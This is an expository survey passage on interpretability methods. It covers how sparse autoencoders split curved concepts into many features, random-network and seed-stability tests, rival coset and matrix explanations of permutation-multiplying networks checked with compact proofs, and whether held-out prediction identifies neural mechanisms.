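Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ goes round once every 24 hours. An autoencoder has eight directions, 45° or three hours apart, and may use only one at a time. It picks the nearest. If the point is at an angle δ from that direction, the best strength for the feature is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. When all times are equally common, δ varies evenly between −22.5° and 22.5°, and the total variance is 1, so the share of variance explained is the average of cos² δ:

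1/2 + sin(45°)/(π/2) ≈ 0.95

An analyst who looks at the inputs that activate each feature will find eight clear concepts, such as "around midnight" and "around 3 a.m.". Each label is accurate, and the reconstruction is very good, but the list doesn't show that the eight features describe one continuous variable. It also puts 1:29 and 1:31 under different concepts, although the network represents them almost identically. Rotating all eight directions by the same angle would move the boundaries between concepts without changing the score.

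The number of concepts depends on the settings:

| Directions | Active at once | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 82% |
| 8 | 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

When the autoencoder uses four directions at right angles, with two active at once, it reconstructs every point exactly, and the same variable appears as four concepts.

### Curved concepts in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. The plots alone are not strong evidence, because they were made with principal component analysis, which is prone to phantom oscillations. But when they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average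 for Thursday, the model's answer probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

Here, an autoencoder *captures* a curve if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct all of it. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different features cover different stretches, as in the clock example. In a test on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, TopK autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active features.

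On Llama, they tried five types of autoencoder and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. In all of these, reconstructing a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupied, and the features overlapped, a result they call *dilution*. For calendar years, many features followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. The features' activations, plotted against the year, looked like the tuning curves of neurons. For days of the week, the boundaries between features depended on the type of autoencoder, as Hindupur and colleagues predicted.

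The structure is still there, since an accurate reconstruction must preserve the shape of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to reassemble it by grouping features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by how similar their directions are instead failed. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround because many features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the groups.

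### Concepts as regions

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) drop the idea that a concept is a direction. Analysts usually interpret a feature from the examples that activate it, so they define a concept as a set of inputs. They then ask when ReLU features can separate one set from the others. The answer depends on a set's *convex hull*, the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. For finite sets of points:

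- One feature can separate a concept if its convex hull does not overlap the convex hull of all the other points.
- A group of features that must all be active can separate it if its convex hull contains none of the other points.

A cluster surrounded by others therefore needs several features, one for each boundary. If a concept forms a ring around another concept, no such group of features can separate the two, because the ring's convex hull includes the middle. These results describe what an encoder could represent, but training may not find those representations.

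In an experiment with a cluster surrounded by other points, the F1 score for identifying the cluster rose from 0.41 with the best single ReLU feature to 0.89 with seven. A feature that seems to respond to an unrelated mixture of inputs may therefore form one side of a precise boundary around a cluster, but an analyst who reads features one at a time would dismiss it.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the features that were active for at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter, then took the one that activated on the fewest tokens overall. This feature matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. A feature for *b*, for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". One rule for *b* scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55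 on the whole vocabulary, so a normal held-out test would have missed the mismatch.

### Adding time and hierarchy

Some researchers have changed the assumption that tokens are independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that summing the loss over tokens is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the concepts at one position are independent of those at the next. It also implies that the number of active concepts does not depend on position. They measured activations in two language models and found that the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance at a given token. The activations also varied in more dimensions later in a text, but surrogate data with constant statistics over time did not show this increase.

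Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first predicts each activation from earlier tokens and then applies a sparse autoencoder to what remains. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as one of the standard autoencoders, so reconstruction was no reason to prefer either. But the predicted part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard features. Some of this difference comes from the design, since a weighted average of earlier tokens is bound to change slowly. A test with misleading sentences is more informative. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and the predicted part grouped the words accordingly, while standard features grouped them according to the misleading reading. Lubana and colleagues note that their method still assumes independence for the part it cannot predict.

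Other designs impose different amounts of structure. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves some features for high-level concepts and trains them to stay similar on neighbouring tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns from the data how long each feature should last, and reports that past features improved held-out reconstruction only in natural sequences. This is a useful null test, because a method that simply imposed persistence might have shown the same improvement in any sequence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average activation over a stretch of text.

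Researchers also often build hierarchy into sparse autoencoders. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the feature closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. The remainder is at right angles to the feature just chosen, which suits hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions. On artificial data built this way, the new autoencoder preserved the relations within and between levels, and standard ones did not. This is good evidence that standard autoencoders can miss a hierarchy, but it doesn't show how often language models contain one.

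Autoencoders can also suggest hierarchies that do not exist. A common rule treats one feature as the child of another if it is active only when the other is. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that this rule often pairs unrelated concepts, and added a requirement that the parent and child work together in the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in artificial clusters with no hierarchy. The features for an inner cluster covered 92–95% of its outer neighbours, versus 70–73% in the other direction, so inner clusters looked like parents only because of their position.

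### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If an autoencoder reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights, in some versions keeping the trained embeddings, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature from examples and used the description to judge which words in new examples should activate the feature.

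In the largest model, descriptions of features from random and trained networks scored about equally well. The scores differed more in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the features come from the text. Suppose each embedding is already a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is the sparse list of coefficients. Multiplying by a random matrix M gives Mx = (MD)z, which changes the directions but not z. An autoencoder could therefore recover z from a random network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation in small simulations, but they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they are.

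The experiment shows that a high interpretability score is not evidence of a learned computation. As Heap and colleagues note, it does not show that features from trained networks are artefacts. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features from random networks usually responded to one or a few words.

Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one test, causal editing, they swapped selected features of, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

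| Autoencoder | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK, a variant of TopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the random versions in the second row match trained autoencoders, although Korznikov and colleagues draw this conclusion about their random versions in general. In that row, "close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction can qualify and still have a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular one, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Truly random directions scored clearly lower, but still high enough that a successful edit is weak evidence that a particular feature belongs to the model.

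The same paper includes a model recovery test in which the autoencoder's main assumptions hold. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features, even in data made of sparse directions.

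### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same data from Pythia 160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

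With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one run had no partner in any other. Many of these had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

One defence is that several lists can describe the same structure equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this if concepts lie on curves, because a curve can be tiled in many ways. But the eight directions in the clock example would pass the seed test, because even after a turn of 22.5° each one has a cosine of 0.92 with one of the original directions. The defence therefore works only if the shapes occupy more dimensions or the features mix several concepts.

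Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give evidence that an autoencoder can find the same subspace in each run but divide it into different features. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in no more than 5%. The unstable features differed between runs but lay in much the same subspace each time. In artificial data with 80 independent directions and 20 directions confined to a plane, features for the independent directions almost always reappeared, while those for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This does not prove that all unstable features in real models come from dividing a shared subspace differently.

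Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the random-network test, most of the stable features disappeared, but the descriptions could still score well. Stability is therefore a better sign of learned structure than a convincing description.

But a method that made the same mistake every time would also be stable. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, yet with a similar number of features active they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Because the method's assumptions are the same in every run, agreement between seeds shows only that the data and the method together determine a feature. Two autoencoders can also work equally well with different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional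 behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Steering and agreement between methods

Supporters often point to *steering*, in which strengthening a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggests. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* notes that steering works for safety-relevant behaviour and that researchers have extended sparse autoencoders to production-scale models. Unlike a description of activating examples, steering can show that a direction affects the output, but it does not show that the direction is one of the model's own units. In the clock example, strengthening the "around 3 a.m." feature would probably make the model talk about the early morning, even though the model has only one variable for time. Bhalla and colleagues add that pushing along a single direction can take the activations off a curve,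 which may explain why steering is often unreliable.

Agreement between methods is more convincing if the methods make different assumptions. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU features would mean little, since both divide the activations with flat boundaries. Number representations are a better example. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found features for the last digit of a year. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the same model also encodes the last digit, as do some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related model. These methods have little in common, so their agreement is good evidence that the models represent the last digit. The results differ on whether the digit is represented as a position on a circle or by a set of separate detectors, and each method found the kind of representation it was designed to find.

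## Can rival explanations of one network be told apart? Networks that multiply permutations

Different methods can lead to conflicting accounts even of a network small enough to test on every possible input. Three teams have studied nearly identical networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Another found almost no evidence of this and described a different procedure. A third proposed an account that explains both teams' observations, and tested it by checking how much of a network's accuracy the account could guarantee.

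### Permutations, cosets and representations

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, such as a shuffle of cards. Three cards have six permutations and five cards have 120. Here ab means permutation a followed by permutation b. The order matters, since swapping the top two of three cards and then the bottom two gives a different result from swapping the bottom two first. Permutations combined this way form a group.

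A *subgroup* is a set of permutations that is complete in itself, so that combining or undoing its members never leads outside it. For example, if three cards start in the order ABC, the two permutations that leave the top card in place form a subgroup. They lead to the orders ABC and ACB. Combining each member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a *coset*. The cosets divide all the permutations into sets of equal size, but the division depends on whether the subgroup's member comes first or last:

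| Subgroup's member | Cosets | What the permutations in a coset share |
|---|---|---|
| First | {ABC, ACB}, {BAC, CAB}, {BCA, CBA} | Where card A ends up |
| Last | {ABC, ACB}, {BAC, BCA}, {CAB, CBA} | Which card ends up on top |

For some subgroups, called *normal*, the two divisions are the same. One example is the subgroup of even permutations, those that can be made with an even number of swaps. Its only other coset contains the odd permutations.

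A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation. If the three cards are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix can describe that rotation or reflection. This representation is irreducible. The *sign* representation, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, is also irreducible.

The permutations of five cards have seven irreducible representations. The two most important here are the sign and the *standard* representation, a counterpart of the triangle that uses 4 × 4 matrices. The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of cards the permutation leaves in place, minus one. It is 4 for the permutation that moves nothing and at most 2 for any other.

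The networks receive a and b as separate one-hot lists of 120 entries. Each of 128 hidden units computes

max(0, L(a) + R(b))

where L and R are lists of numbers that the unit has learned, one number for each permutation. Output weights then turn the units' activity into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Explaining the network therefore means explaining L, R and the output weights. The teams trained their networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and the networks eventually learned the rest, after a delay like the one in modular addition.

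### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ.
2. The hidden units multiply these matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

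If c is the right answer, doing ab and then undoing c leaves every card in place, so the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the clock algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence, mainly from one network. The traces of the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with an approximation built from these traces reduced the loss on unseen pairs by 70%.

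The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. These directions accounted for almost all of the input embeddings and 94% of the output weights. The hidden units divided neatly between the two representations, with seven units for the sign, 119 for the standard representation and two that were never active. Some weighted sums of the units' activity reproduced the entries of ρ(ab) almost perfectly.

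Removing the standard representation of ab from the units' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that results from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

This is very good evidence about which representations the network uses, but weaker evidence that it multiplies matrices. The logits are weighted sums of the units' activity, so if the logits follow the traces, some weighted sums of the activity must give the entries of ρ(ab), however the units produced them. Chughtai and colleagues showed exactly how the units multiply signs, which are single numbers. For the 4 × 4 matrices, they only suggested that something similar happens.

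They also found a hint of a different explanation. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the permutations clustered into cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. But the subgroup varied between runs and the plotting method is partly random, so they could not tell whether the clusters were meaningful.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same design to multiply permutations of five cards, and 100 larger ones to multiply permutations of six (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024). They too began by looking for representations. Then they plotted a histogram of one unit's input from one of the two permutations and saw that it took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members.

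They measured this pattern for a function f, such as L or R, and a subgroup H by

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset) / Var(f)

where the sum runs over all the cosets of H. The score is 0 if f is constant on every coset, and it is always 1 if H is the whole group. As one unit formed during training, its score fell from 2.96 to below 10⁻⁵ in 30,000 steps. Stander and colleagues then searched all 156 subgroups for the one that best matched each unit. Over 99.2% of units scored below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶, which is far too low to be a lucky result of trying many subgroups.

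A unit of this kind can check whether ab moves the top card to the bottom. Number the places from 1 at the top to 5 at the bottom. Suppose a moves the top card to place j, and b moves the card in place k to the bottom. Then ab moves the top card to the bottom only if j = k. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the unit's inputs are:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
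| L(a), if a moves the top card to this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b moves the card in this place to the bottom | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(k − j), so the two inputs cancel only when j = k. The unit is also inactive when the sum is negative, but a partner with both signs reversed is active in those cases. Both units are therefore inactive exactly when ab moves the top card to the bottom. When either is active, the output weights favour the answers that put the top card somewhere else. Checking all 25 combinations of starting place and finishing place identifies the permutation.

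Units without a coset pattern were unnecessary. Removing those that scored 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two were still 98% and 99% accurate.

Stander and colleagues argued that cosets explain most of the evidence for the matrix account. The clearest case is the trace of the standard representation, which for candidate c equals the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these matches will therefore produce the logits that the matrix account predicts, even though it multiplies no matrices.

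The pattern in the embeddings has a similar explanation. Stander and colleagues proved that a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations. For the subgroup that leaves one card in place, these are the standard representation and a constant. The ablation results fit this explanation too, because removing the standard representation removes the information about cosets. Apart from the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden units multiply matrices.

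Besides the distinct values of L and R, they found another pattern that the matrix account did not predict. Units for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Units for related subgroups had output weights with an average correlation of about zero, even though they often used the same representation.

But the coset account was also incomplete. Functions that are constant on cosets usually involve several representations, while the trained units used only one, and Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why.

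### Interventions that both kinds of network pass

Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks, and the results matched all of its predictions. L and R follow different kinds of coset, so swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin the network's performance. Reversing the signs of both should be harmless because the inputs still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Taking the absolute value of each unit's input, instead of setting negative values to zero, should improve performance because each unit could then distinguish negative sums from zero. Noise that raises the units' inputs should do more harm than noise that lowers them, because it activates units that should be inactive.

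Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the number 0 by itself. The networks therefore cannot use the coset procedure. Average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind was as follows:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
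|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

The changes had the same kind of effect on both, so the successful predictions are poor evidence for the coset account. The changes could have refuted that account if, for example, reversing both signs had destroyed the network's accuracy. But they could not distinguish it from other procedures in which two inputs cancel. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions may provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

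Replacing the activation function with the absolute value reduced the loss, which Stander and colleagues found very strange and counted as evidence against the matrix account. Wu and colleagues found a more general explanation. Setting negative values of u to zero gives (u + |u|)/2, and in these networks the u terms cancel when the output weights combine them. Using |u| instead therefore roughly doubles the useful activity, which makes a network that is already right more confident and so lowers its loss.

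A supporter of the coset explanation might reply that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues argue, and so should respond in the same way. But the interventions would then support only the much looser idea that networks use approximate cosets.

### A set of vectors that the matrices permute

Wu and colleagues noticed a pattern that connects the two accounts. Three arrows run from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Every rotation or reflection in the three-card representation moves each arrow onto one of the three, so the matrices permute a finite set of vectors. For five cards, the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They call such a set a *ρ-set* and found ρ-sets in the weights of trained networks. The vectors formed a tetrahedron in a network for four cards and an icosahedron in one for the even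 permutations of five cards.

For the standard representation, the procedure can also be described in terms of cards. The network gives each place m a score s(m), and the five scores add up to zero. It has a unit for each combination of a starting place i and a finishing place j. Let a(i) be the place to which a moves the card in place i, and let b⁻¹(j) be the place from which b moves a card to place j. The unit's activity is

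max(0, s(a(i)) − s(b⁻¹(j)))

The example from Stander and colleagues is one of these units, with i = 1, j = 5 and scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. When a unit is active, it lowers the logit of every candidate that moves the card in place i to place j, relative to the other candidates. Adding up all 25 units gives candidate c the logit

−Σᵢ max(0, s(a(i)) − s(b⁻¹(c(i))))

apart from a factor and an amount that are the same for every candidate. If c = ab, then b⁻¹(c(i)) is the same place as a(i), so every term is zero. For any other candidate, the same five scores appear in a different order. The differences still add up to zero, so if all five scores are different, at least one difference is positive and the logit is lower. The right answer always wins.

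The calculation is easy to check with three cards and scores of 1, 0 and −1. If neither permutation moves any cards, the right answer is ABC, and the logits are:

| Candidate | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

For any other a and b, the same six logits appear in a different order, so the right answer leads by 1 in all 36 cases. Because of this symmetry, later checks need only one pair.

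The new account implies both earlier observations. The number s(a(i)) depends only on where a moves one card, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a) for a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved the converse as well: any function with both properties must come from a set of vectors that the representation permutes. So for one unit's inputs, the new account adds nothing to the two earlier observations combined. It does explain how the units work together: every unit uses the same scores, every combination has a unit, and the output weights match the inputs. By He and colleagues' theorem about training, the units of a similar network have weights of the same simple form.

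The account also explains a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. They had expected networks to learn the two four-dimensional representations about equally often, but in 50 networks the standard one was much more common. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation needs a set of only five vectors, and so 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units. The six-dimensional representation needs 20 vectors and 400 units, and none of the 50 networks learned it. The explanation came after the result, but it follows from the sizes of the sets without any adjustable numbers.

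### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using *compact proofs*, a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

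The proof comes from a program called a *verifier*. It receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. This must hold even if the explanation is wrong. Otherwise, an analyst could get a perfect score by making false claims. A verifier that always returns 0% meets this requirement but is useless. One that runs the network on all 14,400 pairs returns the exact accuracy without needing an explanation. A good explanation should let a verifier guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to run every pair.

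The verifier for the new account works as follows:

1. It checks that the proposed vectors and scores have the required structure, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network on a single pair to find the right answer's lead over its closest rival. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce this lead.
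4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the differences between the two networks could reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the real network may still be right, but the verifier can't count that pair as correct.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five cards and obtained these averages:

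| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| New account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New account, the 55% of networks where it holds | 91.7% | – |

The average is 50.4% because about half of the networks received a guarantee near 100% and most of the others received 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the networks did not fit their account. Some had scores that varied from unit to unit, along with higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably settled on an inferior solution. Others had no unit for some combinations of vectors. The 91.7% figure excludes all 45, so it covers only networks that fit the account.

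The coset account received no guarantee for any network because it leaves too much unspecified. Many choices of L and R cancel at the right times, but some also nearly cancel at the wrong times. The account requires the output weights to be lower for answers in the coset but doesn't specify how much lower. It also omits the bias, a fixed number added to each logit, which was large in practice. Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias to give the coset account a better chance, but the guarantee was still 0%. They also obtained no useful guarantee from the matrix account, which doesn't explain the hidden units' calculation.

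In theory, the time for running every pair grows with the cube of the number of permutations, and the new verifier's time grows with the square. For 120 permutations, the new verifier was only about three times faster. Its 0.75 seconds also excludes the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues automated and ran several times for each network. They kept the version with the highest guarantee, which was legitimate because every guarantee is valid.

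### How much a guarantee proves

A high guarantee is stronger evidence for an explanation than the interventions are. To have one, an explanation must specify an entire network whose weights are close to the real ones, whereas many different procedures would pass the test of reversing signs. But a guarantee does not show that only one description is correct. The version with cards and the version with vectors describe the same idealised network, so they would have the same guarantee.

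A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence and does not refute the coset account. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the coset pattern, and their own account implies that pattern. The 0% shows that their attempt to turn the coset account into a proof left too much unspecified. Someone else might do better, because there is no fixed rule for translating an informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more severe than necessary.

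Wu and colleagues' own account has limits too. It leaves nearly half of the networks unexplained, although they also had units with a single representation and a coset pattern. The researchers discovered this gap only because their proofs failed. The account did about as well for permutations of four cards, where it failed to fit 48% of networks, but much worse for even permutations of five cards, where it failed to fit 78%. The proofs also gave no meaningful limit on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as whether it is right.

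Larger networks will be harder. According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is errors with no apparent structure, which build up through the calculation. A verifier has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in the real network, so an explanation could be nearly correct and still provide no guarantee.

### Cosets in networks that read sequences

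Cosets have since been found in networks trained on a different task. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained networks to read a sequence of group elements, such as permutations, and output the combined result after each one. They sorted the possible results into sets that a network failed to distinguish, then checked whether those sets were cosets. Because they didn't specify a subgroup in advance, the method could have found sets that weren't cosets.

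Transformers often learned only which coset contained the answer. For the 12 even permutations of four cards, one transformer chose the right coset 99.96% of the time but the right permutation only 24.98% of the time, as expected if it guessed among the four members of each coset. The cosets in standard transformers always came from normal subgroups. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each input, also passed through stages based on other subgroups before some of them learned the full task. The architecture therefore affects which cosets a network uses.

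Zhang and Li also studied a recurrent network trained on the even permutations of five cards, and found three directions of its internal state that encoded 20 cosets. The average states for these cosets formed an approximate dodecahedron. The even permutations of five objects correspond to the rotations of a dodecahedron, so its 20 corners are another set of vectors that a representation permutes. In a more specific intervention than the earlier ones, they replaced this part of the state with the same part from a run on a different sequence, then gave both runs the same further inputs. The altered network's predictions followed the coset from the other run. This is better evidence for cosets than a drop in accuracy, because the coset account predicted which wrong answers the network would give.

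## Does predicting unseen data pick out the right mechanism?

Compact proofs can guarantee a small network's accuracy over every possible input, but researchers who study brains and language models have to rely on a sample of inputs. They usually check an explanation by testing it on held-out data. This is good at detecting overfitting, but it is a weaker test of mechanism, because models that work in different ways can make nearly the same predictions.

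### What a simple form misses

A held-out score means little without a comparison. One useful comparison is a *flexible benchmark*, a model with few built-in assumptions that is fitted to the same data. Suppose a cosine explains 60% of the variance in a cell's held-out responses and the noise ceiling is 75%. If the benchmark explains 72%, the inputs can predict at least 12 percentage points of variance that the cosine misses. If the benchmark also explains only 60%, the cosine may be as good as any model, but the benchmark may also have had too little data to do better, so the tie doesn't show that the cosine is complete.

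Neuroscientists often describe cells with a *generalized linear model*, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, such as an exponential. Such a model can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, a cell might fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| | Hand moving up | Hand moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the left | 20 | 0 |
| Hand on the right | 0 | 20 |

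The average rate is 10 for each position and for each direction. If all four cases are equally common, the best generalized linear model without a term for the combination predicts 10 everywhere and explains none of the variance. A decision tree that splits by position and then by direction predicts all four rates exactly. An analyst who tried only the first model would conclude that the cell does not respond to the hand.

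Flexible models also showed that familiar forms miss something in visual and entorhinal cortex. In visual cortex, trained networks predicted cells' responses better than Gabor filters did. In entorhinal cortex, a model with a free weight for every bin detected tuning that the conventional scores had missed. But the size of the improvement doesn't show what the familiar form lacks. To find out, researchers have to interpret the flexible model, and its held-out score is a poor guide to whether their interpretation is correct.

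### Models that predict equally well

One kind of flexible model is easy to interpret, which makes it useful for testing this. It treats the hidden state x of a neuron or population as a ball that rolls over a landscape while random forces shake it:

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here Φ(x) is the height of the landscape, ξ(t) is random noise and D sets the noise's strength. Neurons fire at random, at a rate that depends on x. The ball tends to stay in valleys and needs a push to cross a barrier, so an analyst can read the mechanism from the shape of Φ. The fitting method can start from a flat landscape and repeatedly adjust it to make the recorded spikes more probable, without using a fixed formula for its shape.

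When researchers tried the method on artificial spikes generated from a known landscape, it first found the right shape and then added valleys and barriers that the true landscape lacked. These extra features fitted noise in that particular set of spikes, but they hardly affected predictions. The score on held-out spikes rose quickly and then levelled off, and many different landscapes scored close to the best. The landscape with the best score was sometimes right and sometimes had false features, because held-out spikes contain noise too. Spikes generated from the wrong landscapes had almost the same averages and correlations as the originals.

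With unlimited data, the method reliably recovered the true landscape. With a realistic amount, the researchers instead fitted two separate samples and kept the features that appeared in both, because true features should recur and features that come from noise should differ. The same feature can emerge at different stages of the two fits, so they compared landscapes of equal complexity and looked for the level of complexity at which the two began to disagree. In simulations, the landscape at that level closely matched the true one.

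They also applied this to recordings from monkey visual cortex, where activity switches between strong and weak firing. The landscapes that predicted best differed between subsets of the data, but the landscape that recurred across subsets had two valleys. This suggests that activity jumps between two states instead of fluctuating around one.

Recurrence across data samples does not protect against a mistaken assumption, and neither does agreement between sparse autoencoders with different seeds. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (Genkin, Hughes and Engel, 2021) simulated decisions in which each trial ended as soon as x reached either edge of the landscape. The true landscape was a plain slope. When the fit omitted the requirement that trials end at an edge, it added a large barrier near one edge, and this false landscape had a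 higher likelihood than the true one. The false landscape would probably also score higher on held-out trials and on a second sample, because both would come from the same experiment and the analyst would score them with the same mistake.

### Ramps or steps?

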